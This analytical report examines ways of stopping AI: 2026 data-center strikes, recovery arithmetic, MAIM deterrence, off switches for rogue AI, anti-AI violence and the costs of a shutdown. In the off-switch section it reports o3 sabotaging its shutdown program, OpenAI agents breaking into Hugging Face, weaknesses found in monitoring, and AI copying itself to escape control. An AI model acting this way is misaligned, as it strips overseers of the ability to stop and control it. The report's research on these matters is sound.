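The Yandex strikes also hit AI equipment. The three sites housed all three of the company's supercomputers, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026). The supercomputers used Nvidia's A100 chips, which sanctions make hard for Russia to replace. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher quoted by the Armenian site MITK (2026), says Russia will have to import most of the new equipment while the whole world is competing for it. Mint calls the long-term effect on Russian AI uncertain.

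Yandex is a poor test of how hard it would be to stop a frontier developer, though. Its supercomputers contained fewer than 4,000 Nvidia A100s, a chip introduced in 2020, while a frontier training run can use around 100,000 newer chips. Nearly everything that Yandex and AWS restored or moved was ordinary computing, such as payments and websites. A company can run a website on almost any spare servers, but it can't easily find another place for a very large training run. Frontier training may therefore take longer to recover than these services did in 2026, especially if the attacks are repeated.

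### How long the loss would last

A simple calculation shows how much time the industry would lose. Suppose an attack destroys a share *f* of the world's AI computing, and the rest then grows by a factor *g* each year. If the original amount was 1, the industry gets back to it after *t* years, when

(1 − *f*) × *g*<sup>*t*</sup> = 1

so *t* = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) ÷ ln(*g*), where ln is the natural logarithm.

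If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, losing half of it causes a setback of about nine months (ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.76 years). If methods also improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the combined growth factor is 7.5 (2.5 × 3), and the same loss causes a setback of about four months.

| Share of computing lost | Setback if computing grows 2.5-fold a year | Setback if methods also improve threefold a year |
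|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days | 2 days |
| 10% | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 50% | 9 months | 4 months |
| 90% | 2.5 years | 14 months |
| 99% | 5 years | 2 years and 3 months |

The delay rises slowly with the share of computing destroyed because computing grows exponentially. An attacker who destroyed 99 percent of the world's AI computing, which would take something like a world war, would gain only twice as much time as one who destroyed 90 percent. A small group that destroyed 1 percent would gain less than a week. A state that wanted only to keep computing at its present level would have to destroy half of it every nine months, and models would still improve as methods improved.

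These numbers depend on generous simplifications. The formula treats every chip as interchangeable and assumes that the surviving industry grows at the old percentage rate, so a smaller industry adds fewer chips each year. If the chip factories survived and kept to their original delivery schedule, computing would return to its old level sooner, after about five months if half had been lost and eight or nine months if 90 percent had.

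Several things could also make the setback much longer. Investors might refuse to pay for buildings that an enemy could destroy again. The chip factories might be damaged too, or armies might take their output. Sanctions could keep replacements out of one country, as they do in Russia. If growth fell from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, losing half would mean a delay of about 20 months instead of nine, and losing 90 percent would mean a delay of nearly six years. The second column of delays is also doubtful for very large losses, since researchers need computing to find better methods.

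The calculation covers the whole world, but a real attack would probably hit one country or company much harder than the others. A state could lose years of progress while its rivals lost none. That might matter a great deal to the state, but it would do little to end AI.

### What happened after Osirak

The formula leaves out how people react to being attacked. Scholars have argued about this for decades in studies of nuclear programs, especially Iraq's. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel's government believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs.

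People who consider the raid on Osirak a success point out that Iraq never replaced the reactor and still had no bomb ten years later. They argue that if Iraq had kept the reactor, it might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), a Norwegian political scientist, argues the opposite in *Revisiting Osirak*. She thinks that before Israel's raid Iraq was drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without having firmly decided to build one. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. In her view, the raid led Saddam Hussein to commit far more money and people to a secret weapons program, which tried to enrich uranium at sites the inspectors didn't visit.

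In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), Hal Brands and David Palkki use captured Iraqi records to show that Saddam already hoped in the late 1970s that nuclear weapons would help him fight Israel. The raid may therefore have changed how he pursued the bomb more than whether he wanted one. This is hard to settle because nobody knows how strictly France and the inspectors would have controlled a working reactor. But both sides can agree that Iraq put more effort into its program after the raid, and that the program survived until it was shut down by bombing in the 1991 Gulf War and the years of intrusive inspections that followed.

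Some other cases differ from Iraq's. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another. In *Attacking the Atom*, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann (2011) found that past strikes sometimes delayed a weapons program, but were most likely to succeed when the target posed the least danger. Even the people who carry out a strike may not know how well it worked. After American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, an early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years.

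Governments and data center owners are responding to the strikes of 2026 in ways that should make the next attack less effective. The UAE is revising plans for a large AI campus and may spread it over several sites or put parts of it underground. Vedomosti reported in October that Yandex had told investors it was moving to a more distributed infrastructure. In November, President Vladimir Putin ordered commercial data center operators to reserve 10 percent of their capacity for essential online services. Some Russian companies have started looking for space in Kazakhstan.

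An AI program would probably be easier to rebuild than Iraq's nuclear program, because companies can buy chips openly, while Iraq had to work in secret. A government that had left AI to private companies might also conclude from an attack that it needed a national program, which would resemble what Braut-Hegghammer thinks happened in Iraq.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper describes a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

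Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that tried to build superintelligence before everyone else would threaten all its rivals, whether or not it kept control of what it built. The rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than let it finish. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and bomb data centers if nothing else worked. A state that knew this would not make the attempt. The three writers think states are already in roughly this position, and want them to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by letting others see what they are doing.

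MAIM doesn't require stopping AI for good. If the leading country is six months ahead and an attack delays it by nine months, it loses its lead and much of the reason to race. The calculation above is therefore less discouraging for MAIM than for someone who wants to end AI. But the attacker would have to be ready to strike again, because the project could be back a year later.

Most criticism concerns what states would know and when. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that spies could tell how close a rival was to superintelligence, particularly if the decisive step was a new method rather than a new building. A state might miss a real attempt or bomb a harmless project. David Abecassis of MIRI argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states would need clearer red lines to attack in time.

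RAND, an American research organization, published another critique, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. They question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state gains nothing by attacking first because the other side can still retaliate, whereas MAIM has states protect themselves by attacking early. A frightened government may therefore think that waiting is too dangerous.

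Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence can work without perfectly clear lines. This is true of nuclear deterrence, where leaders have often been deliberately vague. But vagueness is more dangerous with AI, because companies develop new models every few months for ordinary commercial reasons. A government would have to guess each time whether a model was the forbidden project, and any of those guesses could be wrong.

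Hatz describes a proposal by Baum and colleagues, who suggest that AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. This deterrence would protect the data centers that MAIM leaves exposed. A state can't easily adopt both policies, since it would be claiming a right to sabotage its rivals' projects while treating sabotage of its own as an act of war.

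The wars of 2026 show that governments are willing to attack commercial data centers, which makes MAIM's threats more believable. The wars offer less support for the idea that such threats restrain anyone. Russia attacked data centers in Ukraine, and Ukraine attacked data centers in Russia. An official familiar with the Ukrainian operation told MITK that Kyiv wanted to show that two could play this game. In the Gulf, the United States answered Iran's strikes with a strike of its own. But none of these governments was trying to stop superintelligence, and all were already at war.

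A peacetime attack would also be harder to justify. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of war quoted by MITK, says a data center counts as a military target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A civilian laboratory might not meet either condition until it was much too late for MAIM to work.

### Governments acting together

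Governments that agreed to end AI would hardly need weapons to shut down most of the world's AI computing. They could do it administratively, by ordering owners to switch off their data centers, sending inspectors to check, and confiscating or destroying the chips. The staff already know how to shut the machines down safely. Governments might still use force if a state refused to join or broke an agreement.

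Governments have destroyed a large stock of weapons by agreement before. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors confirmed in July 2023 that the last of them had been destroyed. This took 26 years from when the convention took effect, partly because destroying the agents without poisoning anyone required special plants. Scrapping chips should be much quicker. The convention also shows the limits of relying on declarations. Syria handed over its declared stockpile in 2014 but later used sarin again.

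A small hidden stock of AI chips would matter less than Syria's hidden stock of chemical weapons did. A few kilograms of sarin can kill a crowd, but a few hundred chips could do little more than run surviving copies of existing models.

Switching off and scrapping the world's AI hardware would take months or years and would depend on people obeying their governments. It would be too slow in an emergency where an AI system was already acting against its operators.

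### Why there is no single off switch

If a misbehaving system is running only on its developer's computers, the developer can stop it by cutting off its access to other systems or turning off the machines, but must notice the problem in time. According to Axios, OpenAI wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI has already studied that attack, so the claim is little evidence of how well the monitoring would detect an unexpected one. The research nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

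A system might also interfere with its own shutdown. Palisade Research tested this in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model simple math problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 sabotaged the shutdown program so that it could keep working. When they explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the program in seven runs. But the shutdown program was an ordinary file that o3 could edit, and the researchers could always have turned off the computer. A more capable model would be a real problem if it could interfere with every means of stopping it.

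If a system had copied itself onto computers in many countries, its developer could no longer stop it alone. The copies might be on rented machines or on other people's computers without their owners' knowledge. Hundreds of companies and governments would have to find them and act at about the same time, since any copy they missed could spread again. The licensed chips that the Center for a New American Security proposed could help if they were in place before the emergency, but the center says today's versions would need to be made harder to circumvent.

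The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, considers three drastic measures governments could take: nuclear explosions high above the Earth that would damage electronics over a wide area, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI programs that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer concludes that none is likely to be dependable.

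Using nuclear weapons against the AI could wreck hospitals, water supplies and power grids while leaving some of its computers working, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack. Shutting down the entire internet would require extraordinary coordination, because it has many independent operators and no central control. A shutdown would also cut off the people trying to organize the response, and copies of the AI could keep running on the machines they had already reached. A program able to defeat a very capable AI might itself be hard to control.

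Governments could make some of these measures more practical by deciding in advance who has the authority to order a shutdown, keeping communications that don't depend on the internet, and practicing with the companies that run the largest networks. But Vermeer mainly concludes that governments should put more effort into preventing an AI from escaping, because they may have no good way to stop one that has escaped and spread.

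## What attacks have led to and what a complete shutdown would cost

People who attacked AI companies and their supporters in 2026 did far less damage than the armies that bombed data centers. Some of these people endangered lives, some broke windows, and some only trespassed, so a single count of "anti-AI attacks" would hide these differences.

### Attacks on people

Shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April, someone fired into the home of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council, while he and his eight-year-old son were inside. Neither was hit. A note at the door read "No Data Centers." Gibson said at least 15 rounds were fired, according to WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*, while Fox News' *Indianapolis official's home attacked after vote in favor of controversial data center* (2026) gives roughly 13.

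Gibson had supported a $500 million data center in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighborhood in his district. Wu's *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician* reports that residents had protested against it for months. The city's development commission had approved the rezoning five days before the shooting. Police called the attack targeted but did not share details about a suspect or a motive. The note makes a link to the data center likely, but it doesn't show whether the attacker cared about AI or only about local pollution.

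On 10 April someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outer gate on fire. Less than an hour later, police say, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Gold (2026), in *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home held without bail*, reports that he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and their investors. Nobody was hurt at either place.

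California prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, among other crimes, and he could spend life in prison if convicted. He also faces federal charges. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis and has called the case "a property crime at best". In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police have also looked into whether a woman who phoned his hotel was an accomplice, but that is only a suspicion.

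Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a gun from a moving car outside Altman's home. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* reports that police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge. That suspected offense doesn't connect the shooting to AI, so the shooting doesn't belong on a list of anti-AI attacks.

### Damage and trespass

On the night of 15 September about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, according to police quoted in Global News' *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal*. A large AI conference was getting underway in the city. Police arrested a 25-year-old woman near the scene and later released her without conditions. A nearby AI company's building was also damaged, according to *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti* (Wilkins, 2026). The graffiti included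 a call to burn data centers.

Mila was an odd target for anyone who fears advanced AI, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about the technology and signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The vandals may not have known this, or may have objected to AI for other reasons.

In July, activists from the environmental group Extinction Rebellion threw balloons full of chemicals at a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands, according to *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), a report by The Soufan Center, an American research organization that studies extremism. The activists objected to the facility's electricity use and to the power of a few very rich people. Their action was closer to an attack on property than the occupation of a building at Microsoft's site in Amsterdam, which was trespass.

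The Soufan Center followed posts about data centers for a year, mostly on X and Reddit. It found hundreds that used threatening language, a small fraction of all the hostile posts. Most direct threats of violence were against infrastructure, and few were against people. Many of the other threatening posts named no particular place or person and looked more like venting than planning. The researchers searched only for posts about data centers, so they would have missed a threat from someone worried about extinction who never mentioned one.

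### What the attackers gained

There is no sign that any of these attacks stopped a project or changed a company's plans. Gibson said the shooting would not deter him. *Indianapolis Leaders Consider Data Center Halt* (Hedrick, 2026) reports that in July the development commission rejected calls for a moratorium on data centers, but that the council president, Maggie Lewis, planned to propose one herself. Lewis had condemned the shooting in April. The shooting does little to explain the proposal, since residents were asking for a pause because of data centers' possible effects on the community, and many other places considered moratoriums where no shooting had occurred.

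Gibson's opponents can also try to vote him out. In April, organizers with the Black Church Coalition warned him and other councilors to expect a fight at the next election, and challengers are now campaigning on the issue, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026).

Threats drove at least one official from office. The treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned in May, citing death threats, but construction of the data center there had already begun.

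OpenAI did not slow down after the firebombing. Altman wrote that the company needed "to operate in a more predictable way now", but he gave its size as the reason. The company's pauses came months later, after its own agents had broken into other people's computers.

The attack on Altman's home also forced groups that warn about AI to distance themselves from the violence. PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the organization but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). None of the messages openly called for violence, though PauseAI said that one had been flagged as "ambiguous". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said violence had no place in the debate. Stop AI had already expelled a founder who renounced nonviolence. Yudkowsky has long argued that attacks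 by individuals wouldn't stop AI, because only governments acting together could.

Yudkowsky would let states bomb a data center to enforce a treaty, so that last argument isn't a general objection to force. Someone who accepts his view of the danger but loses hope in governments might find the argument a weak reason to stay peaceful. PauseAI's rule against all violence is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on predicting what will work.

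### The extremism label

Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, promised to treat the firebombing as "an act of domestic terrorism". Federal law defines domestic terrorism but doesn't make it a separate crime, so prosecutors charge offenses such as the use of explosives and can ask for a longer sentence because of the motive. US agencies have also adopted a broader label, "anti-tech violent extremism".

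The label lets analysts group people who might turn to violence over AI for different reasons, such as an anarchist, a man afraid of extinction and a neighbor angry about well water. Sorting them by ideology would separate them. Some terrorism researchers think AI will produce more such cases because it spreads responsibility so thinly. A person who loses a job or a benefit to an automated decision may be unable to find anyone who made it, and may blame whoever is most visible. The theory is plausible, but it is based mostly on historical comparisons, and a handful of incidents in 2026 can't confirm it.

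Civil liberties advocates worry about labels like this because investigators can go from watching violent people to watching everyone who shares their opinions. Under the FBI's definitions, advocating a political position is not extremism on its own. But in 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had classified some investigations of nonviolent civil disobedience as terrorism cases, which put some activists on a federal watch list. Members of Stop AI who block a doorway could be treated the same way.

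The risk has grown since September 2025, when President Trump signed NSPM-7, a memorandum that directed terrorism task forces to investigate organized political violence. It listed "anti-capitalism", a view many of AI's critics hold, among the common themes of that violence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, both warned that officials could use the memorandum against lawful dissent.

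A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to identify violent people by their opinions. About 70 percent of Americans, or around 185 million adults, oppose a data center near their home. Suppose 1,000 of them would seriously consider violence. Even a very good screening system that caught all 1,000 and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the others would produce about 185,000 false alarms, or 185 for each dangerous person it found.

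The numbers are invented apart from the poll, but the problem arises whenever a view is common and violence is rare. Police do better when they start from threats, weapons or other conduct. People who believe officials will treat them as terrorists for speaking at a council meeting may also stop going, and those still active would then be the people who never cared for meetings.

### Talk of extinction and talk of inevitability

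After the attack, Altman wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", according to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026). He mentioned an "incendiary article" published about him days earlier and asked people to calm their rhetoric. He also wrote that fear about AI was justified and that much of the criticism was sincere.

The case against extinction talk is that attacking a few companies can look like self-defense to someone who believes they are about to kill everyone. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote of humanity's "impending extinction". Writers who make that claim to millions of people can't choose who reads it, and some readers will be ill or desperate.

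But how frightening a warning is doesn't affect whether it is true. Doctors, climate scientists and nuclear weapons experts also warn the public about terrible dangers. It would be strange to ask researchers who expect a catastrophe to keep quiet about it, particularly when some heads of AI companies have given similar warnings. The researchers can reasonably add, every time they give a warning, that individual violence is wrong and won't work.

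Others blame the opposite message, that AI is inevitable and disruptive. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that such talk can create a sense of desperation. A frightened person who believes nobody can stop AI may conclude that lawful methods such as votes, lawsuits and protests are a waste of time.

If AI could not be stopped, violence against it would be as futile as peaceful opposition. The claim that it is unstoppable becomes dangerous when people conclude only that peaceful opposition is hopeless. It is probably most dangerous when combined with calls to destroy AI, because people then have a reason to act and believe that lawful action won't work.

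We can't tell from the evidence which of them matters more. Moreno-Gama had publicly supported peaceful measures, according to his lawyer, who says his illness explains what he did. The note at Gibson's door didn't mention extinction or inevitability. In The Soufan Center's data, people mostly complained about electricity and water, and the researchers thought stories of undrinkable water and families losing their homes were the most likely to radicalize someone. For people with those complaints, a fair hearing on one building might help more than any change in how experts talk about superintelligence.

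### Do violent campaigns succeed?

The best-known research on this question is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants, that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They classed a campaign as violent or nonviolent by its main method, and counted it as a success if its goal was fully achieved within a year of its peak and the campaign had clearly contributed.

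Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan think the main reason is size. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 members and the average violent one about 50,000, because far more people are willing to march than to fight. A large and varied crowd also has relatives and friends in the police, the army and the civil service, some of whom may stop obeying orders. A government can lose supporters when it attacks peaceful people, and it seldom loses as many when it attacks armed rebels.

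Critics object to how the study sorts campaigns, because many that it counts as nonviolent involved some rioting. It counts the Iranian revolution of 1977 to 1979 as nonviolent, although some of the crowds burned banks and cinemas. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley argued in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018) that rioting by unarmed people has often accompanied moves towards democracy and may have helped bring them about. If so, the study shows that mass movements do better than guerrilla wars, but it is weaker evidence that a mass movement has to be peaceful throughout.

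Another problem is that campaigns don't choose their methods at random. People may take up arms where the government is too brutal for peaceful protest to have any chance, and then lose because of that brutality. Nonviolence still did better when Chenoweth and Stephan controlled for the government's type and strength, but no set of controls can fully rule out this explanation.

Revolutions have also become less likely to succeed. Chenoweth found in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, compared with about 8 percent of violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns still succeed more often than violent ones, but most now fail.

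Chenoweth found that governments rarely survive active protest by 3.5 percent of the population, which would be about 12 million Americans. This finding is of little use for judging whether 12 million people could end AI, because none of the 323 campaigns tried to abolish a technology. Most wanted to change who governed a single country, and could stop once they had done it. A campaign against AI would need many governments to keep enforcing a policy for decades.

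Small groups resemble the attackers of 2026 more closely. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms examined 28 groups that the US government had designated as terrorist organizations. The groups had 42 policy goals between them and achieved 7 percent of them. Those that mainly attacked civilians did worst, apparently because the public concluded that they wanted to destroy the society and could not be bargained with. Some failure was to be expected because the groups' goals were very ambitious, but ending AI everywhere is also an ambitious goal.

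Violence could also help indirectly if it made moderates look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in 2022 with online experiments about animal rights and climate activists. People who read about a faction with radical tactics became more supportive of a moderate faction in the same movement. However, they only read descriptions, and people may react differently to an actual shooting at a child's home.

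By contrast, Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020), a study of the American civil rights era, found that nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic vote among white Americans, whereas violent ones pushed white voters towards Republicans and probably tipped the 1968 presidential election. Wasow used rainfall after Martin Luther King's assassination to separate the effect of riots from other causes, since rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to politics.

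Opponents of AI risk more from an attack than most movements do, because the public already supports them in many places. Their lawful campaigns have won construction bans and elections. An attack that made voters associate those campaigns with firebombs could lose them that support while causing only a few hours of disruption.

### The services people would lose

If a revolt succeeded anyway and permanently shut down every AI system, the losses would depend on how much counts as AI. Chatbots are recent enough that most people remember working without them. A broader definition would also include older programs that learn from data, such as those that block spam, catch credit card fraud, translate web pages and caption speech for deaf people. The outages caused by the wars of 2026 showed how many ordinary services share buildings with AI, and a crowd that wrecked those buildings would disrupt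 those services too.

Some of the most useful AI systems are in medicine. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or screening in which AI sorted the scans by risk and helped radiologists read them. Screening with AI detected 29 percent more cancers and required 44 percent fewer readings by radiologists. A hospital that lost the program could return to the old method if it still had enough radiologists.

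There might soon be fewer people who can do the work without AI, and those who remained might be out of practice. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the clinics introduced an AI system that points out growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones. The study wasn't randomized, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. Still, it suggests that Butler's worry about dependence has some basis, and that AI becomes harder to remove the longer people rely on it.

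A halt would do much less harm here, because the screening programs and chatbots would keep running. The same is true of a revolt limited to frontier models, though a crowd seems unlikely to make that distinction.

### Who would pay

A complete shutdown would hurt shareholders first, since a company like Anthropic would have nearly nothing to sell. The losses would spread to pension funds and ordinary savings. Gita Gopinath, a former senior official at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2025 that a stock market crash on the scale of the dot-com collapse would wipe out more than $20 trillion of American household wealth and cut economic growth by about two percentage points. Her estimate was for an economy that still had AI, and a permanent shutdown would also remove the main reason to expect AI companies' shares to recover.

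But these figures overstate the loss to society. A company's share price reflects the profit investors expect, and some of AI's expected profit would come from wages that employers no longer had to pay. If a shutdown saved an illustrator's job, part of the AI company's loss would be her gain. Society's loss would be the useful things people could no longer make or do, plus the chips and buildings that had no other use.

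Some governments would have to pay the owners as well. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, so confiscating and scrapping chips would probably be enormously expensive. A law that let owners keep their chips but limited the size of training runs would be more likely to avoid that cost. Revolutionaries could refuse to pay, but they would then have to govern a country whose banks had lent the AI industry hundreds of billions of dollars.

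### Medicine and science

Future discoveries are the largest possible loss from a complete shutdown, and also the least certain, because nobody has made them yet. AI has already contributed to some scientific discoveries. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, and working out the shape of just one in a laboratory can take months. Those predictions are ordinary data, so scientists could keep using them after a shutdown but couldn't make new ones.

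AI has also helped to design drugs. In 2025 researchers reported a trial of rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung disease. The company Insilico Medicine had used AI to choose both the drug's biological target and its molecule. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 milliliters more air than before, and those on a placebo about 20 milliliters less. The trial had only 71 patients and mainly tested safety, so larger trials might not confirm the benefit. Those trials would also take years, because AI can't shorten the time needed to see whether patients live longer.

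MIRI's draft treaty would allow narrow tools such as AlphaFold and the screening programs, so a halt under it would forgo only what a far more capable system could add. Supporters of AI often speak as if any restriction would forfeit the benefits of the narrow tools too. Still, people who expect superintelligence to cure most diseases would see the halt as giving up nearly all of AI's potential benefit.

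### Joy's case for giving up dangerous knowledge

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in the *Wired* article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) that people should give up some technologies before they exist. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) and robots more intelligent than people. He thought a small group might one day misuse these with little more than knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons need rare materials and large installations. The technologies could also copy themselves, so one mistake could spread.

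Joy began to worry after reading a passage about machines gradually taking over people's decisions. He agreed with much of it before he learned that Kaczynski had written it. Joy called Kaczynski's attacks murderous, and his friend David Gelernter was one of the victims, but he still thought the argument needed an answer.

His own answer was relinquishment, meaning "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He took hope from the American decision to give up biological weapons. Countries would verify that others were complying, and scientists would take an oath like the one doctors take and report colleagues who broke it. He admitted that verification would be harder than for weapons, since inspectors would be looking into the laboratories of companies with secrets to protect.

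Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects people to merge with intelligent machines, replied most fully in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He accepted that the dangers were real, but thought that giving up whole fields of research would deprive sick people of cures and that only a totalitarian government could enforce a ban. He also thought a ban would fail, because less responsible people would continue the work in secret while those who might have built defenses obeyed the law and stopped. He pointed to computer viruses as a danger that programmers have kept at a tolerable level by constantly improving defenses.

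Kurzweil supported some limits, which he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as a ban on machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. In 2005 he and Joy co-wrote a newspaper article criticizing the publication of the genetic code of the 1918 influenza virus. They disagreed mainly about how broad a ban should be.

Kurzweil's example of computer viruses is a poor guide to superintelligence, because people survive each virus and learn from it. If the first failure killed everyone, nobody would be left to improve the defenses. His point about secrecy is weaker for AI than for biology as long as a frontier model needs a huge, conspicuous data center. The point about totalitarian enforcement is harder to answer, at least for a permanent ban.

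### Surveillance to keep AI from returning

Halting large training runs requires inspectors in data centers, whom most people would never meet. A reversal has to cover open-weight models on private computers, and the authorities could find those only by searching homes or putting monitoring software on every machine. Destroying all AI forever would require watching chip factories, university mathematics departments and self-taught programmers for as long as anyone remembered that AI was possible.

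Even a halt might move in that direction, because limits on research would require officials to monitor what scientists study and discuss.

Bostrom described the extreme version in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he asked what a civilization could do if it discovered a technology that let almost anyone cause mass destruction. One possibility was a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wore a device with cameras and microphones, and officials responded when something looked suspicious. He estimated that this might become affordable at around $140 per person each year, or about $1.1 trillion for the whole world today. He presented it as something a desperate world might need, and acknowledged that a tyrant could use it to rule forever.

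His system depends on AI to watch the recordings, since no government could hire enough people to do it. A state that had destroyed all AI would have to rely on human informers, as East Germany did, and would probably miss a lot. If it kept some AI for the police, only the people with the most power over others would still have the technology, which is close to the situation Herbert's rebels were fighting.

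### Bostrom on timing

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the strongest recent case against long delays. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone alive today will eventually die and superintelligence might be able to cure aging. He counts only the interests of people who already exist.

The basic calculation is short. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, accidents and rare diseases would still kill people, but the average person would live about 1,400 years. Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it gives an expected 1,400 × (1 − *p*) years, which is more than 40 whenever

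*p* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

So a person who wanted only to maximize expected years of life should prefer a 90 percent chance of extinction to never building superintelligence. Most people would find this absurd. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence only doubled the years people had left, from 40 to 80, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would fall to 50 percent. If it added only ten years, the highest acceptable risk would be 20 percent.

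The more practical question is whether to wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay would come too late for around 7 percent of those now alive. If waiting lowers the risk from *p*<sub>0</sub> to *p*<sub>1</sub>, and a share *d* of people die in the meantime, then delay is better for existing people, roughly, when

(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *d*) > 1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>

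This simplified version ignores the ordinary years people live while they wait, which hardly matter beside 1,400.

| Risk if built now | Share who die while waiting | Risk must fall below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% (about 10 years) | 14% |
| 20% | 20% (about 25 years) | 0%, which is impossible |
| 90% | 7% (about 10 years) | 89% |
| 90% | 50% (several decades) | 80% |

Someone who thinks the risk is 20 percent should therefore accept a short delay that brings real safety gains, but reject one that lasts a generation. At 90 percent, even a very long delay is worth accepting for a modest improvement in safety. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and MIRI is about which row describes the world.

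Bostrom considers many refinements, such as giving less weight to years in the distant future. In many of his cases, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly, then pause briefly before full use, when researchers have the actual system to study. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. A revolt would be an especially badly designed pause, since nobody would control when it started or use the time for safety research.

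### The reply from extinction

People who think these costs are small can accept Bostrom's arithmetic but dispute his inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If that risk is 98 percent, building it gives people an expected 28 years of life, fewer than the 40 they already have.

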